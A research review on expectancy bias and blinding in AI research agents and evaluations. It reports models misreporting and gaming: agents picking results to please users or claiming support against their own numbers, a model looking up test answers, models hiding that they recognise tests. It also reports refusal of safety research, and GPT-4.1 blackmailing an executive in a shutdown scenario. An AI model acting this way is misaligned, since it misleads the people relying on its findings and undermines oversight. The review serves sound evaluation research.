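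Because the agents logged every model they fitted, Miao and colleagues could see when the groups diverged. The groups' average estimates were almost identical in the first round and drifted apart over the next nine. The estimates from the models the agents finally chose were further apart than the averages in round ten. Miao and colleagues call the drift "exploration", since the agents were trying different kinds of model, and the final increase in the gap "selection". Both contributed substantially to the gap in this experiment and in three others, on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

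Exploration can favour a belief through the choice of how to measure immigration. An analyst can use the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) or the flow (recent net arrivals). In these data, models using stocks tended strongly towards negative estimates, and models using flows towards positive ones. The odds that a model used flows were about twice as high for the pro-immigration agents as for the anti-immigration agents.

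The agents' notes show a different way that prompts can affect findings. Two agents with opposing prompts ran simple regressions and got nearly the same slightly negative results. The anti-immigration agent took them as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted them, and planned to adjust for those differences. Either response is reasonable, but an agent that looks for faults only in unwelcome results is like the physicist who stops correcting mistakes once the answer looks right.

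Little of this was visible in the final reports. A separate agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, checked the 160 reports from the four experiments for serious methodological errors and passed 137. The gaps above come only from reports that passed. People with PhD-level training in statistics also checked 40 of the reports, without knowing which prompt had produced each one or that an AI had written it. A majority of the three reviewers passed 31 of them. These rates are rough because the reviewers often disagreed. The AI reviewer's pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing prompts. Reviewers saw a summary of the chosen model but not the other 99, so Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among the analyses the agent could have run.

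But besides mentioning a belief, these prompts told the agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible, and every round began with the words "Recall your perspective on this research question." An agent could take that as a cue to stay in character.

### A stated wish and a known answer

Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for welfare, so Miao and colleagues could not tell which group of agents was further from it. Allen and Peterson (2026) avoided this problem in *Intelligence Without Integrity* by simulating the data. They generated five years of prices for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. The merger raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in the other three. The increases were gradual, and the data also included seasonal swings and random shocks. By the end, the true average increase across all six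 departments was 4.17%. A sound but simple analysis should find about 2%, because it averages over the whole period after the merger.

Allen and Peterson gave the data to 14 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with three versions of a request. In the neutral version, the user wanted "to determine whether" hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the positive version, the user wanted "to show that" they do, and in the negative version, to show that they do not. Each model answered each version 30 times, except the four Google models, which answered 15 times because they were more expensive to run. Allen and Peterson repeated everything with a copy of the data relabelled to describe shops and revenue instead of hospitals and prices, for a total of 2,160 responses. They then removed labels that would identify the model or the request, and GPT-5.2 extracted the conclusions.

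For the best-performing models, the positive request generally raised the estimates and the negative one lowered them towards zero. The fall was especially large for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the most accurate under the neutral request. The overall pattern was the same in the shop data. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model can find more ways to analyse the data and is better at working out what the user hopes for.

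They measured how far a model gave way to the negative request as

compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under the negative request) ÷ neutral estimate

If a model's estimate fell from 2% to 0.5%, to take invented numbers, its compliance would be 0.75.

This score may exaggerate the link between accuracy and compliance. A model that misses the price rise under the neutral request has no correct estimate to lower, whereas a model that finds the rise can lower its estimate to zero. Allen and Peterson also count an answer of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. A model could therefore calculate 2% both times, but appear to have cut its estimate to zero because it called the result a real rise under the neutral request and statistically insignificant under the negative one. The experiment clearly shows that the requests moved the conclusions of several strong models away from a known truth.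 The claim that better models are more compliant is less secure because it rests on a comparison of only 14 models.

### Estimates and verdicts

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, measured estimates and verdicts separately. They tested Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 on the same immigration survey that Miao and colleagues used. Both are coding agents, programs that let a language model write and run its own code. In each run, the agent wrote a plan before running any analysis, carried it out, and then gave a verdict on the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent did 20 runs per prompt.

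With the default prompt, Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3. Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to explore other defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". With this prompt, Claude Code found support in 18 of 20 runs and Codex in 5.

Claude Code's estimates barely changed. The share that were negative and statistically significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent changed its methods, for example by using ordinary linear regression much less often, but the new methods gave a similar range of results, so anyone who compared only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

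Alizadeh and colleagues trace the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance what will count as support, such as negative and significant estimates for at least four of the six survey questions. Eleven of Claude Code's 20 default plans contained an explicit rule, compared with 8 of the 20 plans it wrote under the confirmatory instruction. Without a rule, the agent can decide that mixed results count as support.

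Alizadeh and colleagues' own counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. None of the 11 default runs with a rule ended in support, but at least 6 of the 8 confirmatory runs with a rule did. So either the rules had become easier to satisfy or the agent did not keep to them. They describe three runs in which the agent loosened its standard. In one, it chose "support" because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction. In another, it accepted a p-value of 0.10, twice the usual limit.

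### Facts and tone

In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a language model a finished summary of some results and asked what the results showed. The model did no analysis, so any distortion had to arise in the reporting. The four summaries they used described a real effect, an apparent effect that was due to the length of the responses being compared, a large study that found nothing, and a study too small to settle the matter.

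Each summary came with one of four instructions: to be neutral, to be completely honest, to be as "brutally critical" as possible, or to make the strongest case that the findings mattered. There were 30 responses to each combination of summary and instruction, 480 in all. A judge model compared every response with the correct interpretation and separately flagged wrong conclusions and language that was more positive or negative than the results warranted. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of responses with a wrong conclusion, then the percentage with a slanted tone.

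| Results | Neutral | Honest | Brutally critical | Seeking significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 97 / 100 | 3 / 47 |
| Apparent effect due to length | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 83 | 0 / 13 |
| No effect, large study | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 7 / 100 | 0 / 90 |
| Study too small to tell | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 70 / 100 | 100 / 97 |

When instructed to be critical, the model cast doubt even on the real result in 29 of 30 responses, citing problems such as the sample size or the suspicious uniformity of the effects.

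The 100% in the bottom row isn't an expectancy effect, though it looks even worse than the other results. When Balani and Panda asked for signs of significance in the small study, the model usually declined to claim any and called the result a clean null, which such a small study cannot establish either. This error was in the opposite direction to the one the user wanted.

The tone figures are hard to count as failures, since a user who asks for brutal criticism should expect a critical tone. They do, however, contradict Balani and Panda's conclusion that a confounding factor in the data blocks both kinds of distortion almost entirely. The confounding factor blocked the wrong conclusions, but the critical instruction still slanted the tone in 83% of those responses. Each row comes from one model reading a single summary many times, so the percentages may reflect those four texts more than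 real effects or small studies in general.

### When a stated belief does little

Miao and colleagues' agents diverged without any instruction to favour a result. Alizadeh and colleagues ran a similar test on the same survey and found almost no effect. They told agents that they were social scientists who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favoured tougher immigration laws. For both Claude Code and Codex, the average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, very slightly away from the stated belief. Verdicts supporting that belief rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, increases that could be due to chance.

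*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) also found that beliefs had only modest effects. Its 4,946 runs used four language models and three datasets, on racial bias among football referees, the speed of programmers who use AI, and television news and political views. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was probably false, and others that they were already convinced it was true. The difference between these two groups was small. Other agents were told to search exhaustively for supporting evidence, and the most extreme prompt added that the user did not care how they found it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between this prompt and the sceptical one, depending on the dataset.

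An AI auditor with access to the full transcripts rejected 57% of the runs with the extreme prompt, compared with 21% to 23% of those with a neutral prompt or a stated belief. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences between prompts but did not remove them. The auditor caught more than Miao and colleagues' reviewers did, perhaps because it could see the whole search, but the behaviour it was checking was also much cruder.

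Even explicitly asking an agent for a result does not always work. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Samuel Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results, treating them as scientific misconduct. But the agents did search for the largest estimates when the researchers presented this as a way to report uncertainty.

Several design differences could explain why the two immigration experiments had different results. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with a default. The default prompt in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment also wasn't quite neutral, since it mentioned that an earlier study had found no general effect. The language models differed too, though Miao and colleagues got similar gaps when they switched from Claude Code to Codex with GPT-5.4.

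Feedback most likely explains the difference. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to write a plan before running anything and then follow it, while Miao and colleagues' agents saw their results after every round and could change course. In the first round, before any feedback, Miao and colleagues also found almost no gap. If feedback is the explanation, a belief has little effect on an agent's first choice of method and matters mainly once the agent has a result to accept or question. Running the same prompts with and without the ten rounds would test this. A simpler possibility is that the reminder at the start of each round kept the belief prominent, which the same test could check by including runs without the reminder.

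A narrower task is a less promising explanation. Bertran and colleagues told their agents exactly which quantity to estimate, which might have left little room for a belief to affect the result. But Miao and colleagues still found a similar gap when they also fixed the quantity in advance.

### Supplied and spontaneous expectations

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the expectation by writing it into the prompt. An agent can also form a spontaneous expectation, based on what its language model learned in training or what its own early results seem to show. For example, an agent that reads the sentences about Mary and John may remember the 2022 paper and expect head 9.9 to copy names, even if the prompt doesn't mention this. Experiments with supplied expectations can establish that an expectation can change an agent's conclusions, but not which expectations agents form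 by themselves or how strong these are.

Some of these prompts may also not have supplied expectations at all. A user who wants "to show that hospitals did not raise prices" may be asking for the best case for that view, as a client might ask a lawyer. An agent that makes that case has followed an instruction and need not have misread any evidence. Allen and Peterson reply that an assistant can present results sympathetically without changing the estimates. That is a sensible standard for agents, but it doesn't explain why the estimates changed. The confirmatory prompt given to Claude Code was even more clearly an instruction rather than an expectation, since it was an open request to select supporting results.

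The results of Bertran and colleagues and of Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that obedience accounts for most of the largest shifts, because instructions moved conclusions much further than beliefs did. The best evidence that expectation itself has an effect is the gap Miao and colleagues found, which also appeared on shuffled data, though the agents may have been acting out a role there too. The distinction between obedience and expectation makes little difference to someone who reads only the final report, but it matters a good deal to someone designing a blind, because an instruction can be left out of the prompt.

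There is less evidence on expectations that don't come from the prompt. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents repeated the published findings on football referees from memory instead of analysing the data. Cuccarese's comparison of rankings with and without gene names also tested the model's own expectations, since the prompt expressed no preference for any gene.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 research tasks drawn from published work. Each task described the earlier research and an unresolved problem but withheld the published conclusions, so the agents had to reach their own. Eight combinations of language model and agent software attempted every task, giving 800 runs. A judge agent then read the logs, code and reports, and found that the agent had reasoned backwards from a conclusion it intended to draw in 39.2% of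 runs and had left contradictory evidence unaddressed in 60.8%.

These figures suggest that agents often settle on an answer too early, even when nobody has told them what to find. But Fei and colleagues had no comparison group, so the figures can't show that prior expectations were the cause. An agent might commit to a conclusion because it remembers something similar, because its first result pointed that way, or because it has to submit a report and has no other explanation to offer. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, although labelling an agent's intended conclusion takes more interpretation than a task like finding a missing file.

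Miao and colleagues' shuffled data could provide a cleaner test. If agents with no stated belief analysed many different shuffles, their estimates should be positive about as often as negative, so a consistent tendency in one direction would have to come from the agents.

None of the experiments involved interpretability. An interpretability agent has similar freedom, since it chooses which sentences to test, which components to switch off and how large a change to count as important. Unlike an analyst with a fixed survey, it can also run a new experiment whenever the last one was ambiguous. More experiments could correct a mistaken expectation, or they could give the agent more results to choose from. Researchers often supply expectations in this kind of work. The AuditBench agent's instructions contain one, and a researcher who asks an agent to "confirm" that an attention head copies names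 supplies one unintentionally.

### What hiding the hypothesis would remove

Leaving the user's beliefs and wishes out of the prompt would remove every effect of a supplied expectation described here, because the agents would then have identical prompts. This is easy to do and protects against careless wording, but not against a user who wants a particular answer, since that user has no reason to blind the agent.

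Sometimes the belief can't be left out, perhaps because it is part of a longer set of instructions. Hiding the variables' names might then work. An agent told to hold strong views on immigration could not easily act on them if the immigration figures appeared as "variable 7" and the survey questions were also disguised. But neutral names would not work if the agent knows which result the user wants, such as that variable 7 has no effect. Allen and Peterson's models shifted in much the same way whether the data were about hospitals or shops, which suggests that these shifts did not depend on the subject.

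Spontaneous expectations are harder to deal with because they aren't in the prompt, so a designer can't delete them. Hiding the hypothesis would not have blinded the agents that remembered the referee study, since they could recognise it from the dataset. To prevent that, a blind has to conceal the rest of the task's identity too.

An expectation can also form during the work, as it did for Rosenthal's experimenters after their first raters gave their ratings. An agent that sees the results of its first ten models may then defend them. If the agent has no access to the raw data, a hidden offset with a secret sign, as in the KTeV experiment, could keep it from knowing the direction of its results.

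An agent that doesn't know the hypothesis also can't judge whether the data support it. That judgment has to be made separately, and it is the step where Claude Code was so easy to steer. Giving it to a second agent that knows what the user wants would bring the problem back. When the results are numerical, a short program could apply a decision rule that the researchers fixed beforehand.

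## Do interpretability and safety agents recognise what they are studying?

Some of the agents that analysed the football referee data recognised the dataset and repeated its published results from memory. An interpretability agent could easily do the same, because researchers keep studying the same few circuits. Haklay and colleagues checked for this in their own agent, and their study is the most direct evidence so far.

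### Six published circuits

The agent that studied head 9.9 does not have to find a circuit. A human researcher gives it one that other people have already identified, and the agent explains what each component does. It has four tools:

- Attention patterns show which earlier words a head draws on.
- The logit lens translates a component's output into the words that the output makes more likely.
- Activation patching swaps a component's output between sentences, as in the run on head 9.9.
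- A fourth tool numbers the words and word fragments in a sentence, so that the agent can point the other tools at the right place.

The agent works in rounds of guessing and testing, and its instructions require it to run patching experiments and base its conclusions only on actual results. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then used the finished descriptions to group components that seemed to do the same job.

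Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits from the literature. To grade the agent's description of a component, a judge model (OpenAI's GPT-5) picked the published description that matched it best. The agent's description counted as correct if the original researchers had given the chosen description to the same component. The last column shows how often descriptions would count as correct if the judge picked at random.

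| Task | Model | Components | Published descriptions | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 | 17% |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 14% |
| Greater-than (completing a range of years) | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 other components | 2 | 50% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 | 33% |
| Coloured objects (recalling an object's colour) | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 33% |
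| Entity tracking (recalling what is in a box) | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 25% |

This test is lenient, since even a vague description passes if it is closer to the right option than to the others. The agent did fairly well on it.

A much simpler "one-shot" system did about as well. Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools and explained the component in a single pass, without running its own experiments. Haklay and colleagues partly attribute the similar scores to the grading, which doesn't account for how a system reached its answer. They note that the agent tested its ideas on new sentences, which the one-shot version could not do. The scores also fit two other explanations. The fixed results may have been enough to choose between a handful of options, or both versions may have relied on what Claude already knew, in which case extra experiments would add little.

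The published descriptions are not always right either. One paper describes head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 text samples and found that the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that repeated the paper's description would have scored better on this head than one that relied on its own experiments.

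### What Claude remembered

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit directly. They gave it the circuit's name and one example sentence, but no tools or web access. Claude named the 2022 paper and listed the heads by number and role. The answer they published includes all 16 heads in five of the six groups, adds two that don't belong, and omits the two heads in the sixth group. GPT-5's answer was less accurate. It identified the two main name movers correctly but gave some other heads the wrong role and wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

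Little of this knowledge was visible when Claude worked as a research agent. It did not say that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terms. It slipped occasionally, as when the one-shot version described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Its account of the circuit was also imperfect, which Haklay and colleagues found most surprising because Claude effectively knew the answer. Someone who read only the agent's transcripts would probably have concluded that it was working from scratch.

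Claude may have failed to give the answer it knew because it didn't connect the task with the circuit. The direct question named the circuit, while the agent's instructions, as printed, contain only the sentences, the component's number and general guidance. Claude may instead have recognised the task and still followed the instruction to rely on experiments. It may also have used its memory without writing this down. The direct question tested only whether Claude knew the circuit by name, not whether it would recognise the circuit from example sentences or let that knowledge influence its conclusion.

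Later models have probably memorised more. Haklay and colleagues' paper lists the heads and their roles for all six circuits, so a model trained on it could recall circuits that Claude Opus 4.1 could only guess at.

### The noise test

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments on the IOI task, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results. Each time a system used a tool, their software shuffled the output and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

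reported result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

When α is 0, the system sees the true result, and when α is 1, it sees only the shuffled one. A system that worked purely from memory would do equally well at any value of α. Haklay and colleagues tested α = 0 and six values from 0.5 to 1, with three runs of each.

For both the agent and the one-shot version, accuracy barely changed up to 0.7 and then fell clearly. Haklay and colleagues conclude that memory alone can't explain the scores. They say accuracy may have held steady up to 0.7 because Claude remembered the answer or because it detected the real pattern despite the noise.

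The second reading is more plausible than it may sound. Suppose head 9.9 puts 0.87 of its attention on the correct name. With α at 0.7, the correct name keeps at least 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.26, while the shuffle gives 0.7 × 0.87 = 0.61 to an arbitrary word. In a single sentence, the arbitrary word looks more important. Over ten sentences, though, the larger weight lands on a different sort of word each time, while the smaller one always lands on the person who isn't giving. Blinding is even easier to see through with the logit lens, because the shuffle moves the probability to random entries in a vocabulary of about 50,000, and the name may be the only candidate that makes sense.

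The fall in accuracy at high noise also has more than one explanation. An agent with no memory of the circuit would do worse once the results were scrambled, but so would an agent that remembered the answer and reported it unless the results contradicted it. So the test shows that Claude paid attention to its data, but not where its hypothesis came from.

Haklay and colleagues ran the noise test only on IOI, but also running it on a circuit Claude had never read about could have helped. If Claude's accuracy on that circuit also held up until 0.7, memory would probably not be needed to explain the IOI result. If accuracy fell much earlier, memory probably contributed to the IOI score. Haklay and colleagues also propose grading agents by swapping components inside the model, which needs no published answer but wouldn't reveal whether an agent had remembered one.

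### A report that contradicted its own numbers

If recall did override an experiment, the result might look like a case in *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026). *The Story is Not the Science* presents MechEvalAgent, a group of agents that check interpretability research by reading the report and the code, then rerunning the code. It tests MechEvalAgent on 30 projects: ten replications of published work by an agent, ten investigations of open questions by an agent, and ten projects by human researchers.

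One replication was of the IOI circuit. The research agent selected a set of components and measured how much of the behaviour they could produce without the rest of the model. Its measure was the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the same gap in the full model. A good circuit should come close to 100%. This one came to −4.2%, which means it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent nevertheless wrote in its report that the circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

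Bai and colleagues suggest that memory of the published work may have influenced the agent. That would fit, since the conclusion roughly matches the literature but is false for the experiment. But in the replication projects the prompt also included the hypothesis, so the agent did not need to remember that work to know what it was supposed to find.

The open questions are a useful comparison because the agents had no established circuit to remember. In one, an agent claimed to have found the components that GPT-2 uses to recognise unanswerable questions, but disabling them had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components, which contradicts the claim. General over-optimism is enough to explain that report and could also explain the IOI report.

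Some of the agents' errors did not make their results look better. When replicating the acronym circuit, the agent calculated its main measure of fit from only the first 20 examples, without saying so, and got 0.66. MechEvalAgent used the full dataset and got 0.72, so the shortcut had made the result look worse.

An agent doing research on the web provides clearer evidence of recognition. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that the model worked out which public test it was taking and looked up the answers. In a correction to the model's system card, its official safety and performance report, Anthropic says it found that the model had solved 11 problems in unintended ways in one set-up. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, and the model still got 8 of the 11 right. The overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The model may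 have used leaked answers on some of the 11 without recognising the test, but the rerun shows how to measure a leak's effect on a result.

### Does the target know that it is being tested?

In safety research, the target model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They measure it by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test, or by searching its reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested.

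In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate how test-like 746 transcripts were. Some transcripts came from tests and others from ordinary use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

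Whether a model says it is being tested depends heavily on how the question is worded. On two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the task, but usually did when asked where the task had come from. Both answers are defensible, since a real piece of work can also serve as a test. Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked, and leave open whether models act on what they notice.

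*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for automated safety research because the tested models played research assistants at an AI company. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research, while another model simulated the users and the computer system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

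Souly and colleagues also tried to find out how models recognised the tests. They took coding tasks from the institute's own use of Claude, ran them in the simulation, and asked models to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. Yet the same models could identify the sabotage scenarios as tests. The simulated surroundings were convincing, so the remaining clue was the task itself, a clue that disguising names and files would not remove.

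None of the models sabotaged the research, but Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to take part. Their refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research, for example whether it would make models less autonomous. This is fairly direct evidence that knowing the aim of a safety study can change what an agent does. A biased finding may be harder to notice than a refusal.

A model may also recognise a test and say nothing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only the remarks would have made the newer model seem much less aware. Haklay and colleagues' agent was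 similarly silent about a circuit it knew.

Reading a model's internal activity might reveal recognition that the model doesn't mention, but Donnelly and colleagues found that current methods are unreliable. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to include the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to avoid discussing tests in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of method they tried consistently predicted the symbol from the model's internal activity. The symbol appeared mostly in answers to exam-like questions. In one set-up, it appeared in 99.7% of answers to a standard multiple-choice exam, but in only 5.0% of answers to a set of harmful requests designed to test safety. So a method that predicted the symbol might still miss recognition of safety tests.

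### Does recognition change behaviour?

The strongest evidence that recognition can change behaviour comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity while leaving the prompt unchanged. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing the model's tendency to remark on being tested made it more likely, in some cases, to misbehave when given a tempting opportunity. The intervention may have changed other things in the model, but differences between prompts can't explain the result.

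Most other evidence is correlational. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control robots in simulation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% when it didn't. Suspecting a test may have made the model more careful, or the most obvious hazards may have prompted both suspicion and care.

Suspicion can also push a model the other way. In one *SayDo* episode, a model considered that the "correct" response might be to refuse, but reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. This is an expectancy effect in the target, and its direction depended on what the model thought the examiner wanted. Overall, *SayDo* found that suspicion did not systematically influence outcomes. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study of open reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested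 had small effects at most.

Recognition matters for some models in some situations, but there is no single way to correct the results for it. Recognition can also prevent a study from reaching any finding. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator did not consider the results reliable.

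### Do judges favour their own models?

A judge model may recognise the author of a finding, or simply prefer the way that author writes. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested this with 620 medical questions from doctors. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers, including its own, in random order and without the authors' names. For each answer, the measure of self-preference was

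rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive bias means the author ranked its answer higher than the others did. If the others put an answer fourth on average and its author puts it second, the bias is 2. The bias compares rankings of the same answer, so a model isn't penalised for writing good answers and ranking them highly.

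All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the names visible, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places, so hiding the names, the obvious way to blind a judge, did not reduce it.

Models probably favour their own outputs partly because they write and judge by the same idea of a good answer. Judges may also recognise their own style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger self-preference for outputs that the judge identified as its own. This doesn't show that recognition caused the preference, because judges may be more likely to identify an answer as their own if they like it.

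Other studies have found much less self-preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human ratings to adjust for quality and found no significant self-preference in any of three model families. *CAREBench* (2026), which grades how models handle risks to children, found no strong pattern of self-preference among its judges. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges from the Gemma and LLaMA families slightly favoured their own family, while a Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own.

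How answers are graded may explain some of the disagreement. Ansari and colleagues' judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5, and on those scores only four of the eight clearly favoured their own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. A ranking forces a judge to choose between good answers, which a fixed standard may not do. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that differences in quality can also be mistaken for bias. Ansari and colleagues avoid this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer, but their doctors had not finished grading the answers, so it isn't clear whose rankings were more accurate.

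None of these studies graded interpretability findings. In Haklay and colleagues' study, GPT-5 only had to match Claude's descriptions to a fixed list, which leaves little room for favouritism. A judge choosing the most convincing of several open-ended reports would be more prone to it. Using a judge from another company should reduce self-preference, but it won't necessarily prevent the judge and the agent from recalling the same finding, since both Claude and GPT-5 had learned the IOI circuit.

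### Blinding the agent and blinding the target

Blinding the research agent does not blind the target, the model it is studying. Louis Thomson's system, Prism, illustrates this. It is a group of agents that investigate whether safety tests measure what they are supposed to. In Thomson's example, the target was GPT-4.1, playing a company's email assistant. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and the test recorded whether it resorted to blackmail. Prism changed sentences in the target's instructions to see which ones affected its behaviour.

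One agent in Prism chose the hypotheses and knew which transcripts came from which version of the instructions. A separate Analyst agent compared the transcripts without this information, and a model from a different company checked its classifications. This blinding should keep the hypothesis from influencing how the Analyst classifies an ambiguous email. But GPT-4.1 saw the same rather contrived story, and could have recognised it as a test. More realistic emails might keep GPT-4.1 from recognising the test, but they would not stop an unblinded Analyst from favouring the hypothesis. For the same reason, an audit of a chat model with a planted behaviour needs separate blinds for the agent and the target.

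The target model can also reveal the condition to the agent studying it. One version of the instructions told GPT-4.1 that an oversight team would read its private notes. If GPT-4.1 had mentioned the team in those notes, an Analyst reading them could have guessed the condition. This leak is less likely because the Analyst's measures covered only outgoing emails.

In this comparison, the Analyst found that GPT-4.1 used the affair as leverage in 94% of runs with the original instructions and 86% with the oversight team, a difference that could be due to chance. The test's own score, which counts only threats sent to the executive, fell from 85% to 60%, mainly because GPT-4.1 had begun to send threats through colleagues. Thomson did not run an unblinded Analyst for comparison, so it isn't known whether the blind had any effect.

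### How often does recognition change a finding?

Nobody has measured how often recognition changes what a research agent reports. The answer depends on two quantities:

share of findings changed = share of tasks recognised × share of those in which recognition changes the finding

Studies of evaluation awareness estimate how often target models recognise a test, at least when asked. No comparable figure exists for interpretability agents. Haklay and colleagues showed that Claude could recall one circuit by name, but not how often it recognised that circuit, or any other, from the sentences in its prompt.

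Even less is known about how often recognition changes the finding. Measuring this would require the same agent to interpret the same results with and without the clues that identify the task. The closest evidence is Anthropic's rerun, in which 3 of 11 answers were no longer correct once the leaks were gone, but those were factual questions with definite answers. For interpretability, an easy first test could use the IOI report in Bai and colleagues' study. Researchers could give an agent the −4.2% result without the task's name, the example sentences or the expected conclusion, and see whether it still reports strong support.

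## How can a real task be disguised?

A fair comparison of this kind has to remove the clues without changing the evidence. Cuccarese has published a procedure, called epistemic blinding, for doing this with tables of data. It produced the two rankings of colorectal cancer genes in which KRAS came first under its own name and fifth under a code number. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent for interpretability.

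### Epistemic blinding step by step

The procedure changes only the prompt, so it works with any language model. It has six steps.

1. Find the identifying columns. The researcher picks out every column whose entries the model may have read about, such as gene symbols, share tickers or authors' names.
2. Assign codes. A program collects all the names, shuffles them and gives each one a code such as Gene_088. A gene that appears in several tables gets the same code in all of them, so the model can still combine the tables.
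3. Look for subtler leaks. Market value and sector, for example, are enough to identify most of the largest companies. The researcher lists such columns and decides whether to rescale each one, sort its values into broad bands or drop it.
4. Shuffle the rows, since their order could also be a clue.
5. Run two sessions. One fresh session receives the coded table and another receives the same table with the real names, which is the unblinded control. The researcher compares the two lists, the ranks and the reasons given.
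6. Decode the blinded answer by turning the codes back into names.

Column headings, units, numbers and dates stay visible. Disease names are a borderline case, because they prompt the model to recall what it has memorized, but it can hardly rank drug targets without knowing the disease. Cuccarese also advises against hiding informative names, such as systematic chemical names, which describe a molecule's structure, and drug names ending in "-mab", which indicate monoclonal antibodies.

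*UniRank* (2026) uses a similar method to have a language model estimate university rankings. It replaces each university's name with a random code and the titles of its papers with "Work 1", "Work 2" and so on. It also deletes countries, links to papers and published rankings, but keeps citation counts and other figures. A few raw totals might still identify a very large university, and the third step is meant to catch this kind of leak.

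A stricter disguise gives the model no access to the data. In an earlier stage of Cuccarese's project, a Claude model improved a program that scores about 20,000 human genes as possible drug targets. Claude only rewrote the program, which received each gene as a list of 22 numbers. In six rounds, the average percentile of approved drug targets rose from 68 to 82. Claude later added a rule that ranks genes with direct genetic evidence above genes that only resemble them. Cuccarese presents this as a discovery made without seeing any gene names. It may also have been an informed guess, because the printed formulas contain the names of well-known biology models, from which Claude could probably identify the subject. Any language model trained on biology papers could then suggest that mutated genes make good targets.

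### What changed when the names were hidden

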